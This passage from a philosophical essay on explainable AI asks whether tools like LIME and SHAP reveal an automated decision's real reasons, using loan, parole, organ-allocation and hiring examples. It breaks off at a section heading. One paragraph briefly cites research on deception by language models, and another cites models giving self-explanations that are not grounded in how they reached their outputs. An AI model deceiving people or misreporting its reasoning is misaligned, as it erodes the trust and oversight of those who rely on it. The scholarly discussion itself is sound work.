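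They admit in a footnote that the appeal court would want to know about any evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. This exception deserves more than a footnote, because a bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, and the bribe would be irrelevant if only the stated grounds counted. Appeal judges seem instead to presume that the trial judge's motives were proper until someone gives them cause to doubt it. Some legal review also works differently from an appeal. Babic and Cohen note that a US court may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds that the agency relied on when it acted.

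The comparison works best where people can assess an argument without knowing the motive behind it. Babic and colleagues describe a judge deciding whether the phrase "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act covers wetlands. Her wish to protect wetlands does not make her reading of the statute any better or worse, because anyone can check her argument against the text and the history. Motives are harder to ignore when the law lets a judge choose among several acceptable outcomes, as it often does in sentencing.

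Babic and colleagues' main example of an automated decision is a queue for kidneys. A program has placed a patient called Tom fairly low, and he demands to know why. They think that the output of LIME or SHAP would not be the program's motivating reason, and that it would be a normative reason only by luck, since these methods are designed to find a good approximation and not what is morally relevant. They would have people justify Tom's place by asking how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. People might add that race, ethnicity and religion must not count, whatever the consequences.

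Some results are very hard to justify on any such grounds. In an extreme version, the queue holds 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties and 50 unhealthy white patients in their fifties. The program gives the first 50 places to the white patients, and Tom, who is Black, is in place 57. Babic and colleagues can think of one defence, that the hospital drew the places at random. They accept that a lottery might be a fair way to share scarce vaccines in an emergency, but think it would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate organs.

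That defence also depends on what really happened. A fair draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so anyone who saw the list would have strong reason to doubt that there had been one. The hospital could not justify the list by pointing out that a lottery *could* have produced it. Babic and colleagues allow a justification to rest on the process, the outcomes or both, but one that rests on the process has to describe that process accurately.

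### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can readily understand it. They compare it to paracetamol, which patients trust because of clinical trials, regulators and their own doctors, even though scientists still do not fully know how it relieves pain. They also argue that understanding does not guarantee trust. They imagine a simple, public and otherwise fair rule for allocating organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Learning how this rule works would make people trust it less.

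The paracetamol example shows that people can reasonably rely on something without knowing its mechanism. But in a drug trial, researchers can compare patients who took the drug with those who did not. A lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has much weaker evidence that its refusals were right. The sports car example also supports the other side, since people know to distrust that rule only because they can read it. In a black box, the same flaw could go unnoticed for years, because an auditor would have to think of checking for red sports cars.

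Babic and colleagues think a lender could not hand justification to another program. LIME and SHAP run automatically, but justification requires weighing one moral principle against another, which they consider a human task, at least for now. Data can show what people do or prefer, but that does not settle what is right. Their example is the Moral Machine, a project that asked large numbers of people whom a self-driving car should save and drew moral conclusions from the most common answers. They point out that slavery was wrong however many people supported it, so a majority is not enough. Savulescu has argued for using public preferences only within a process of reflection in which people adjust their principles and their intuitions until the two fit together. If a lender let a chatbot write Steve's justification and nobody weighed it, Steve would not get the kind of justification Babic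 and colleagues have in mind.

Justification therefore takes a lot of work, and Babic and colleagues do not demand it everywhere. They would not expect it for each prediction in high-speed trading. They think people may have a right to it when an institution allocates something scarce, such as medical care, and that in many cases between these extremes people could apply for one, as they apply for an appeal. A justification forces those in power to say something that others can challenge, and it can show respect for the person who loses out. Babic and colleagues reject its use as an "opiate for the masses", a phrase that recalls the "moral sedative" that Babic and Cohen saw in the parole clerk's story.

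### What changed after 2023

Babic and Cohen considered and rejected this position in their 2023 article. They returned to the man whose date turned him down for his height and then went out with someone shorter. When he complains, the date replies that height is a permissible reason for rejecting people, so the explanation was sincere in the externalist sense. Babic and Cohen thought the man would find this a little too clever. He had asked why he was rejected, and a list of acceptable reasons doesn't answer that question.

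Babic and Cohen already knew that appeal courts take opinions at face value, but they considered this second best. They relied on the principle, associated with Kant, that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. Judges often cannot report their real motives, so the law does not require them to. If judges could do so, Babic and Cohen wrote, it would be "a fantastic trait of their written decisions". They thought algorithms could meet this higher standard, because a designer can choose a model whose steps from input to output are visible.

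By 2026 the appeal court had become the example to follow. Babic and colleagues were now considering models trained on images, genetic data or health records, and wrote that the motivating reasons in such cases "are not accessible to us". The same Kantian principle that had excused judges now excused the institutions using these models.

They still hold that LIME and SHAP fail to reveal motivating reasons, and they have not given up on simple models for critical decisions. They mention that such models are difficult to scale and that the developers of leading systems usually do not want to switch to them. Only the difficulty of scaling fits the Kantian argument. If a developer could use a simpler model, preferring not to does not cancel a duty to use one.

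The new position also claims more than its main argument supports. Babic and colleagues say that the right to a justification is what really matters to people subject to automated decisions, including loan applicants. Yet on the credit data in the competition that Rudin described, interpretable models did as well as black boxes, so Steve's lender may not need the excuse. A justification also doesn't solve the problem of the two pilots, in which Goose had to know what really made Maverick slow down. If the lender convinces Steve that its policy is fair and that his file fell short, he still may not know whether to pay off his debts or stay longer in his job. Babic and colleagues accept that a justification may give people no practical way to change the result. They value it for other reasons, but someone who wants to plan will need more than a justification.

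### Grounds that everyone could accept

A bank and a loan applicant may also disagree about what counts as a good justification. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, calls a bank accountable to an applicant when it has to justify its conduct to her and may face a sanction if she finds the justification inadequate. The bank might cite its model's past success, the science behind a psychometric test or, more fancifully, divine providence. The applicant might doubt machine learning, the scientific method or God. If the bank's standards always prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if the applicant's always do, one person with unusual views could block even the most accurate and responsible system.

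Binns's answer is public reason, the idea that those who hold power over others must defend its use on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund: even if the Pope knew God's will directly, that alone would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Equality of opportunity is a more suitable ground, because people of different faiths can share it. Philosophers have mostly applied public reason to laws. Binns extends it to companies that decide by algorithm, though he allows that governments may face a stricter test. Public reason also limits what people can complain about when a decision goes against them. A tenant whom landlords used to favour for his religion has no complaint if a new scoring system removes the advantage, because religion was never an acceptable ground for it.

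Public reason requires quite a lot of information about the real decision. Binns mentions online lenders that track how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly, because these habits correlate with repayment. Reasonable people might reject that as a basis for refusing a loan, but they cannot debate it if the lender can write "insufficient income" to every low-paid applicant it turned down for scrolling too fast. Binns expects a bank to describe where its data came from, how often its model errs, why it set the threshold where it did and what it has done to prevent discrimination. These are facts about the system in use, so a bank could not meet the demand with a justification that merely fits the decision.

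Gillis and Simons also think that justification should guide the governance of algorithms, and they want it to focus on whole systems instead of technical explanations for isolated individuals. Binns is more hopeful about post hoc methods than Babic and colleagues, and calls some of them promising. He thinks that if a bank can say only that a neural network produced the result, people may decide that its justification fails by default. But he adds that a system's purpose sometimes matters more than its mechanism, as when people want to know whether a search engine favours popular pages or new ones.

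### The judge who cites remorse

Babic and Cohen describe a judge who cites a lack of remorse only when sentencing Black defendants. This is a hard case for any version of the view that a good justification is enough. If a lack of remorse is a proper ground for a longer sentence, and none of these defendants showed remorse, then each opinion is justifiable, even though the real reason for the severity is racism. An appeal court that read the opinions one at a time could uphold them all.

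This judge might fail Schwartzman's test. Someone who really believed that a lack of remorse calls for a longer sentence would believe it about white defendants too, so the pattern suggests that the judge does not believe the published reason. The judge could reply, perhaps sincerely, that a lack of remorse permits a longer sentence without requiring one, and that the white defendants received mercy. The wrong then lies in how the judge chooses whom to spare, which none of the opinions mentions. Schwartzman discusses a test from Kant that fits the case better. A judge who decides on the principle that criminal defendants always lose could not announce it without defeating its purpose. The same is true of the principle that a lack of remorse counts only against Black defendants.

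Defenders of justification can reply that we can evaluate many opinions together. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes, partly because the explanations people want are hard to extract from the systems. An auditor could compare the sentences of Black and white defendants who had committed similar crimes and shown no remorse. She would need evidence of remorse from outside the opinions, because the judge mentions a lack of remorse only when the defendant is Black.

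Suppose she examines a less consistent judge and finds 100 such defendants of each race. The judge added a year to the sentences of 60 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones. If the groups are otherwise alike, she can attribute about 40 of the 60 longer sentences to unequal treatment, because only 20 Black defendants would have received the extra year at the rate for white defendants, but she cannot tell which 40. A court could still order new hearings for all 60, and this would be a real remedy even though nobody had established why the judge added the year in any single case.

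An audit's results do not always show whether a rule is justified, however, and the actual grounds for the decisions then become relevant again. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and discovers that it is four times as likely to refuse Black patients as white ones. The rule may still be sound if the white patients are in fact sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's tests miss illness more often in Black patients. Babic and colleagues say the verdict depends on why the gap arose, which cannot be determined from the refusal rates alone.

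The hospital could find out without learning how a program ranked each patient, by using a better test to re-examine some of the patients it refused. With a model, an auditor can also change one entry in a file and run the case again, which she cannot do with a judge. To justify refusing Steve because of his debts, a lender would need checks like these to show that no forbidden factor or proxy tipped the decision, and that it does not approve people with similar files and debts as heavy as his. If it does approve them, heavy debts are not a sufficient ground even by its own standards.

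## The case that an explanation can state a model's reasons

An auditor who changes one entry in Steve's file and runs the model again learns something about what the refusal depended on. Several philosophers think that a simple description of this dependence can give a model's reasons, in the same sense that people give each other reasons. A loan officer who tells Steve "I was worried about your debts" names one consideration and leaves out nearly everything else, including what happened in her brain, and people accept it as her reason. On this view, a post hoc explanation can give a model's reasons in the same way if it names the right considerations.

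### Dennett's three stances

The view draws on work that the philosopher Daniel Dennett began in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and continued for decades. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. People who take the physical stance use the laws of physics and what they know of the thing's materials, which works for anything in principle but usually takes far too long. Those who take the design stance ignore the materials and ask what each part is for, as someone might predict what a chainsaw will do from a diagram of its moving parts. Those who take the intentional stance treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

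Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Nobody could predict its next move in time by calculating the flow of electrons through its chips, and tracing millions of lines of code would not be much better. But an opponent can assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position. She can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect one of the top few. The same assumption lets her explain a move afterwards. If she says that the computer moved its knight to protect its queen, that is enough for another player to judge the move.

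None of this requires the computer to have a mind. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Stephen Stich explains that Dennett counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it will act rationally.

### Beliefs, aims and prediction

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies the intentional stance to neural networks that classify people or images. He argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision was justified from an explanation that tracks the system's behaviour and describes the decision in terms of beliefs and aims, or something with a similar structure. The explanation need not be complete or reproduce the computation.

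Zerilli argues partly that a machine doing a person's job should meet the standard that people meet, but he also defends each condition separately. He says that citing beliefs and aims makes an explanation short enough to use. He imagines a council that bans tall buildings. The council could scan its members' brains before the vote, but residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that influenced most members, such as a wish to protect the local recreation grounds.

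Prediction matters because a stated reason must have actually influenced the decision. Zerilli takes this to mean that if events were replayed, we could reliably predict the same outcome from that reason. He would accept explanations that predict a network's behaviour at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their own behaviour, though he admits this may be impossible to measure. He also says that prediction is not enough. Someone with an exact copy of a lender's model could predict every refusal without knowing why any of them happened.

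Zerilli's main example is a network that scores prisoners who are up for parole, using 80 facts about each one. Those facts are the equivalent of some of the network's beliefs. The rest are generalisations it picked up in training, which an explanation program has to find. Suppose the program finds that the network rates people as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence is above 8 on a ten-point scale, or if they have offended many times. Anyone could then predict a low score for a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence was a 7. If the program found instead that the network associates Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner could challenge his score without knowing any of the network's weights.

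Zerilli means that something about the network plays the part that a belief plays when we predict a person, not that the network literally has beliefs. He also doesn't claim that such an explanation makes a decision good. The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on wolves and huskies fits his pattern very well: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow, so this is a wolf. The explanation is useful because it shows that the reason is bad.

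Zerilli thinks people sometimes need a deeper explanation, at the level of design, for example when the account in terms of beliefs and aims predicts badly or when engineers have to repair a malfunction. He also discusses correlations that seem to make no sense, some of which are easy to explain. A model might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the model counted asthma in a patient's favour would have to learn about the treatment before she could tell whether to follow the model's advice. When a correlation has no known explanation, even a detailed account of the network may not be enough to judge its advice.

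### A manager who disagrees with the system

Zerilli is mostly concerned with people who assess a decision after it is made. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, consider someone who has to make one. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager who has the final say after a program ranks job applicants. Baum and colleagues want a person in this position because otherwise there may be nobody to blame when the program wrongs an applicant, since its developers may have tested it carefully and been unable to foresee the result.

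But putting Herbert in charge doesn't make him responsible for everything that follows. If someone turns on a light and a fault she could not have foreseen electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Suppose the program marks down an applicant called April because she is a Black woman, and Herbert follows its advice because a trustworthy body has accredited it. He is responsible for rejecting April, but Baum and colleagues think he is not responsible for discriminating against her, because he was not in a position to know he was doing so. If he had seen that the program relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might have become suspicious and checked how it ranked similar candidates.

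His position is worse when the program's shortlist differs from his. Herbert has put April in his top three for her work experience, her grades at Yale, her foreign language and her time abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and the program leaves her off its shortlist. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, Herbert can't tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her.

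Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is either pointless, because it agrees with what Herbert would have done anyway, or impossible for him to use responsibly. This is a little too strong, because agreement from an independent source can properly make him more confident, and they concede that a track record will settle some disagreements. If the program had been right in nine of its last ten disputes with him, he could reasonably defer to it. But he still would not know whether it was wrong about April, or whether the people it got wrong were mostly Black women.

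Herbert has to be able to find the program's mistakes, so he needs its motivating reasons and not just good reasons for its advice. Baum and colleagues therefore deliberately define a motivating reason loosely, as information that plays a certain role in determining the output, even if the program is not aware of it. On this definition, to ask for a model's reasons is to ask which information played that role, though Graff rejects the idea that a model has reasons at all.

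That information is difficult to get because the program may have no reasoning process, or its process may be spread over thousands of artificial neurons or too alien for people to grasp. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons people give for their own actions are also approximations of something much more complicated. They suggest building a simpler system that makes much the same recommendations for similar applicants and is designed so that people can properly attribute reasons to it. LIME's list of important features would be a starting point, but someone would still have to turn those features into reasons. Baum and colleagues leave open how many reasons to give and how to show their strength.

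April's case shows why the design of the simpler system matters. If the program penalises a combination of strengths, removing any one of them may raise her score. A surrogate that gives each strength its own coefficient could then make them all negative. Herbert would think the program penalised good grades and foreign languages, and would probably conclude it was broken. The surrogate can show him the real pattern only if its designer thinks to include a term for the combination.

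### What a simplified model may leave out

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends LIME by comparing it to models that scientists use despite knowing they are false, a comparison Páez had drawn before him. He first gives the strongest form of the critics' argument. A surrogate computes something different from the black box and does not always give the same result, and a model with both faults probably gives people too little understanding to be useful. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but denies that they therefore give little understanding, because many successful scientific models have the same faults.

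The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature and amount. It assumes that the molecules do not interact, which is false of every real gas, and the van der Waals equation is more accurate. Students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases, because under many conditions the interactions make almost no difference. Biologists leave out even factors that do affect evolution when they explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, because ignoring population size and sex makes it easier to see how sharing benefits the giver when bats can return the favour.

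Fleisher identifies three benefits of such idealizations. They make a model simple enough to follow. They mark what makes no difference, often by setting it to zero. They also bring out one causal pattern by suppressing others. He finds all three in LIME, which produces a short sum, greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affected the result, and concentrates on small changes, the kind a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

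Fleisher admits that a bad model can also be simple. He treats these benefits only as evidence, and says that an explanation model must also fit the data and predict well. He concludes that nothing in principle prevents a surrogate from giving real understanding, but allows that successful uses may be rare at the moment. LIME and SHAP can pick different features as the most important for the same decision, and in a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, he called such disagreement one of these methods' biggest problems. He also thinks a lender should tell an applicant that her income was too low only if her income drove the decision.

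Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that Fleisher shows what these methods aim to do, but not whether they succeed. Her example of a failed idealization comes from the Dutch health institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the institute limited the modelled spread of nitrogen from roads to five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This simplification put too much blame on farmers, and the institute later removed it.

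Sullivan proposes tests that could separate good distortions from bad ones. One is to remove everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box still gives the same result. If Steve's letter cites only his debts and his short time in his job, the lender could neutralise the rest of his file and check whether the model still refuses him. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test. Another test is whether the surrogate and the black box give the same result for every input. A surrogate could pass that test without using the same features as the black box, so Sullivan thinks an explanation may have to pass both. She thinks LIME and SHAP are at risk of failing.

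She also points out that physicists know roughly where the gas law fails, while most people who receive an explanation know little about how it simplifies the model. Applicant A, for example, had no way to know when the formula would fail.

### Reasons inside the network

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, look for reasons in the network's own neurons rather than in a surrogate fitted to its outputs. A neuron is a small unit that turns the numbers it receives into another number, called an activation. They run the network on a sample of inputs and record one neuron's activations, which form its "reasons vector". They then calculate how strongly the neuron "speaks for" a proposition about the input, such as "this image shows a 3", where "speaks for" is a technical term for the result of a formula.

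The formula uses two sets of probabilities. Before anyone looks at the neuron, each sample input w has a probability b(w), and usually these are all equal. To take the neuron into account, multiply each b(w) by e raised to the power of the neuron's activation on w, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call the new probabilities b′. The probability of a proposition A is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs for which it is true, and its strength is

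D = ½ log [ (b′(A) / b′(not A)) ÷ (b(A) / b(not A)) ]

D is therefore half the logarithm of the factor by which the neuron changes the odds of A. The neuron raises those odds if D is positive and lowers them if D is negative.

Suppose the sample has only four images.

| Image | Activation | e to that power | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
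| Another 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| A 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| An 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The probability of "this image shows a 3" rises from 0.5 to 0.83, so the odds rise from 1 to about 5.05. The neuron's strength for this proposition is half the natural logarithm of 5.05, which is 0.81. The odds of a 7 fall from 1/3 to about 0.09, which gives a strength of −0.65. So one neuron can have a strength for many propositions at once.

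Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a small network that classified handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy, using a sample of 1,024 images. For each digit, they found the 20 neurons, of the 128 in the layer before the output, that counted most strongly against it. They then showed the network images of that digit and replaced each of these neurons' activations, a, with m − 3a, where m was the neuron's average activation. This raised a neuron with zero activation to its average. For every digit except 1, the network changed its answer every time.

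Hornischer and Leitgeb report no comparison with 20 neurons picked at random, which is an important gap because changing any 20 of the 128 neurons by that much might disrupt the network. Their reverse experiment is more convincing. They showed the network images of other digits and changed the 20 neurons that most strongly indicated a chosen digit, this time to m − 5a. For seven of the ten digits, the network switched to the chosen digit about 60 percent of the time, and random damage would be unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer so often. In a small language model that classified film reviews, they changed ten of the 896 positions in the last layer and reversed about 98 percent of its correct classifications, in both directions.

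The strength alone cannot show that these neurons contain the network's reasons, because it depends only on when a neuron is active. A neuron with no outgoing connections could have a high strength for "this is a 3" and no effect on the answer. Hornischer and Leitgeb model their reasons on reasons for belief, as black clouds are a reason to expect rain. Their formula measures how far a neuron's activity ought to shift an observer's estimate of the digit. This is closer to having a reason than to acting for it, so the "because" that Davidson asked for has to come from the interventions. A neuron that passes both tests carries information that helps to determine the output, which is roughly what Baum and colleagues require.

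Another difficulty with the digit example is that "this image shows a 3" is the network's answer, not a reason for it. Telling Steve that a neuron strongly supported refusing him would be no more helpful than telling him that the algorithm's output was "no". He would need to know which neurons supported "this applicant has heavy debts" and see evidence that changing them changed his score. The method could in principle supply this, because the formula works for any proposition that is true of some sample inputs and false of others.

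### Several stories that fit the same behaviour

The main weakness of this approach is that it cannot distinguish between propositions that are true of the same inputs. If the two 3s in the table were also the only images in thick ink, the neuron would support "this image is in thick ink" with a strength of 0.81, the same as for "this image is a 3". Such coincidences are rarer in a larger and more varied sample. Explanations in terms of beliefs and aims face the same problem whenever two features usually occur together.

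Zerilli discusses a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, which the model does not use. An explanation that cited race might still predict the scores quite well. Zerilli calls such an explanation misleading "in some measure" but valuable, because it would draw attention to the correlation. Yet it seems to satisfy both of his conditions, since it is short, describes a belief and predicts the scores, even though race was not the model's reason. Rudin thinks ProPublica made the mistake of citing race in this way when it explained COMPAS. To exclude such explanations, Zerilli would have to require correct predictions for altered cases as well as ordinary ones. If an auditor changes only the race in a prisoner's file and the score stays the same, the explanation that cites race is false.

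Altered cases can also settle subtler questions. Baum and colleagues imagine that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. Herbert's program might cancel the credit it gives April for Yale, or it might count the bribe separately against her. Herbert needs to know which, because he might accept only one of these.

| Applicant | If the bribe cancels the credit for Yale | If the bribe costs five points |
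|---|---|---|
| Went to Yale, no bribe | 5 | 5 |
| Went to Yale after a bribe | 0 | 0 |
| Bribe failed, did not go to Yale | 0 | −5 |

"Without the bribe, April would have scored five points more" is true on both accounts, so it doesn't show which one is correct. Baum and colleagues raise this objection to explanations that mention only what would have changed the result. But an auditor could tell the accounts apart by checking how the model scores an invented applicant whose mother's bribe had failed.

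A model's aims can also be ambiguous, although Zerilli considers them rather trivial in networks of this kind, which have no ulterior motives. Suppose a lender trained its model on its loan officers' past decisions. The lender could describe the model's aim as avoiding bad loans or as repeating the officers' decisions. If the officers were usually right, both descriptions will predict nearly all the scores. They will differ for the applicants the officers misjudged, who may be the very people with a complaint.

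Testing cannot resolve every ambiguity. One account of the lender that multiplies points for income by points for savings is that it treats income as the reason to lend and savings as making that reason stronger. Another reverses these roles. Both accounts give the same score for every possible applicant, so no experiment on the outputs could favour either. On Dennett's view, there need be no deeper fact about the lender's model that makes one of them true. Applicants A and B would get the same advice from either account, so the lender could reasonably choose whichever they found easier to understand.

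## The case that a model has no reasons to report

On Dennett's view, it is not a problem if two equally accurate accounts of a lending rule name different factors as the reason to lend. Other philosophers think neither account can be right about the reason, because a model does not act for reasons. If they are right, an explanation program can neither reveal a model's reasons nor hide them, and it is a mistake to ask whether the model is sincere.

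### Graff's two arguments

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that a model has no reasons to report, disagreeing with Zerilli and with Baum and colleagues, who defend talk of a model's reasons. Theories of reason explanation fall into two main families, and Graff thinks explanations of black-box models fit neither.

In the first family of theories, which includes Davidson's, a reason explanation identifies a state or disposition of the agent that led to the action. Some such states, like the loan officer's tiredness, do not qualify. An agent has a motivating reason only if she takes some consideration to count in favour of what she does. Graff finds it unclear how the workings of a black-box model could ground that attitude.

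A scoring model lowers Steve's score because a number from his form passes through a set of weights. An officer who refuses him over his debts thinks debts are a good reason to refuse, and if she learned that they had no bearing on repayment, she would think she had made a mistake. The model's weights would stay the same until someone retrained it. Training does respond to evidence, since it changes weights that predict badly, but the finished model does not go back to that evidence when it scores Steve. In the first argument, Graff concludes only that it is "unclear" whether models have reasons. This puts the burden of proof on those who say they do, but it does not show that no model could have them.

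Research on deception by language models has run into a similar problem. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) borrows Davidson's distinction and asks for causal evidence that an objective of the model's own organises its behaviour. Training and the prompt can explain the behaviour without such an objective, and as of September 2026 no known experiment had settled whether one is involved. Showing that an aim came from outside the model would not settle whether it is the model's own, because people also get many of their aims from parents and employers.

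The second family consists of interpretative theories, on which a reason explanation shows a decision in a good light from the decision-maker's point of view. Graff infers that whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought the decision worth making. The explanation also assumes that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. Graff argues that black-box models, and the methods people use to explain them, do not meet these conditions.

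If Steve asks a loan officer why debts matter, she may answer that people with heavy debts miss payments. If he adds that he owes most of the money to his mother, who doesn't want it back, the officer can say whether that changes anything, and her answer will show whether she is worried about missed payments or only following a rule. LIME would give him a coefficient for debt. An auditor could remove the mother's loan from his file and see how the score changed, but this would not show what concern, if any, the model had. Someone could answer Steve's first question by citing the aim of telling good borrowers from bad, but that aim is the lender's, and it doesn't help answer his question about his mother's loan.

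A language model will answer as many of these questions as Steve asks, but Graff requires the answers to be accurate. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that such answers have no grounding in the process that produced the first output, and calls them "exoplanations". The "cannot" in the title is now too strong, because later experiments found that some models have a limited and unreliable ability to report their internal states.

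Graff would rather treat the output of explanation methods as something other than reasons, such as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons can create false expectations and possibly lead people to rely on a system too much. The disagreement with Baum and colleagues is partly about the word, since they define a motivating reason loosely on purpose, but the word affects what people expect. Suppose Herbert, the personnel manager, hears that the program's *reason* for dropping April was her short stay in her last job. He may assume that the program took into account that the firm had closed, as a colleague with the same reason probably would have. If he hears only that short stays lower the score, he has no such assurance and is more likely to check.

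### What people want when they ask why

Taylor reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what people want from explanations. After a car theft, engineers may ask what force broke the window, while a friend of the thief asks what possessed him to do it. Automated decisions can prompt either kind of question. Taylor imagines a mortgage applicant who learns that a lack of long-term loan history made a difference to the refusal. Loan history may have counted because a long one suggests responsible borrowing, or only because it goes with being well off. The second basis is arguably less fair, so the applicant cannot judge the decision without knowing why loan history counted. For Taylor, this means knowing the motivation and justification behind the decision.

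Asking for the reasons behind a decision treats whatever made it as a rational being, like the person who asks. Taylor thinks it is as wrongheaded to ask this of an automated system as to ask a cloud to explain why it rained, or to blame a tree for dropping a branch on a car.

The model differs from the cloud in that a lender chose it and set the cut-off. Taylor allows for this by saying that a system may have reasons "by proxy" from the company that uses it, although companies often keep those reasons secret. Even a completely open company may have fewer reasons than the applicant hopes. If training found the link between loan history and repayment, perhaps nobody at the company decided that loan history should count. The company could then honestly answer only that it uses whatever predicts repayment. This is a reason for using the model, and the applicant can object that a lender with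 that policy has chosen not to care whether the model is really measuring wealth.

Taylor compares the recommendation to judge automated systems by their outcomes to the philosopher Kate Manne's definition of misogyny, which is based on what women face rather than what misogynists think. Taylor would also judge a secretive company by its outcomes until it opens up and it makes sense to ask for its reasons again. Publishing a model's weights, however, would not give it motives. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would serve individuals who want control over their own lives, such as Steve, who could not learn from a table of approval rates whether to pay off his debts.

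### Describing a cause and giving a reason

The word "because" can introduce a cause or a reason, so they are easy to confuse. In *Reasons and 'because'*, Freitag (2024) separates the two uses with the example of Mary, who is going to London. If she says she is going because John is there, she is giving her reason. After a lecture on neurophysiology, she might instead say she is going because her "XYZ-neurons" have fired, which describes a cause.

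Mary can say that her neurons firing is *probably* why she is going to London. It would be very odd for her to say that John's being there is probably why she is going, unless she had found herself on the way to the station with no idea why. She would also respond differently to learning that each explanation was wrong. If she learned that her neurons hadn't fired, she would still intend to go and would look for another explanation, but if she learned that John wasn't there, she would cancel the trip.

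Freitag concludes that when Mary gives a reason, she expresses a belief on which her plan rests rather than putting forward a theory about herself. Other people can only describe her reason. An onlooker, Marty, may be right to say that Mary is going to London because John is there, even if she wants to see Joan and John lured her by having someone tell her that Joan was in town. Marty would also be right if John were a scientific genius who had made her neurons fire from a distance, though she would then have no reason at all. An explanation using "because" can therefore correctly give the cause of an action even when the agent had a different reason or none.

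Freitag does not discuss AI, but the distinction helps with a sentence such as "refused because income was too low". When an explanation program prints it, the sentence is at best a description of a cause, which may be false but cannot be insincere. A clerk who reads it out to Steve is in Marty's position. She is insincere if she knows that income had nothing to do with the refusal, but she is then misrepresenting her belief about the model. Only someone who gives her own reason can be insincere in the fuller sense of misrepresenting what she acted on.

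The lender is in Mary's position, because the refusal is its own act. "We refused you because your income was too low" is worded as a reason. But a lender that relies on a black box and a surrogate often has only a hypothesis about why the score was low, so to be honest it would have to write "we probably refused you because of your income". No lender writes that, because it would amount to admitting that it hadn't decided anything.

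The lender's next step can show which kind of "because" it meant. Suppose Steve proves that the lender misread his payslip and that his income is well above the limit. If low income was the lender's reason, it should reopen the case, unless it had another sufficient reason all along. If it leaves the refusal in place and reruns the program to find a different factor, it is acting like Mary after the lecture, looking for a new explanation of something it will do anyway. This test does not show that models lack reasons, because the refusal may disappear if someone corrects Steve's income and reruns the model, much as Mary's plan disappears with her belief. The case that models have no reasons depends on Graff's arguments. If those arguments succeed, Freitag's distinction shows where to look for sincerity.

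### Sincere and insincere lenders

On this view, only the people and institutions that adopt an explanation can be sincere or insincere, and their sincerity is a separate matter from the tool's accuracy.

Suppose a lender's managers want to stop lending in Steve's part of town. They can't do so openly, so they choose a model that gives income a lot of weight, knowing that incomes there are low. The explanation program correctly reports that Steve's income lowered his score, and the letter gives this as the lender's reason. Income did cause the refusal, just as John's presence in London caused Mary's trip, but the managers' reason was to avoid lending in his part of town. An auditor who compared the letter with the model would find nothing wrong, and would have to read the managers' emails to discover the deception.

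A second lender wants to treat people fairly and believes its program's output. The program also produces a report showing that its surrogate fits badly for one applicant in three, but nobody has opened it. Steve is one of those applicants, and the reason in his letter is false. This lender is sincere but careless, so a requirement to read the report would help. The same requirement would do nothing about the first lender.

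A lender can also turn a hypothesis into a reason by adopting it as a rule. If it refuses a loan to everyone below a certain income, low income becomes its reason whatever the model computes. The lender has to follow the rule as well as state it, which includes approving people who clear the limit and whom it has no other reason to refuse. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* develops the related idea that giving a reason commits the giver to future conduct.

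The same issue arises in administrative law. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argued in 2023 that administrative law is concerned with the reasons an official actually considered, and that a black box cannot supply them because it has no motivations. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* replies that reasons can justify a decision without having come from anyone's motivation. That may be so, but where US courts hold an agency to the grounds it relied on, its staff would have to adopt the justifying reasons when they make the decision, not after someone sues.

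### Companies and committees

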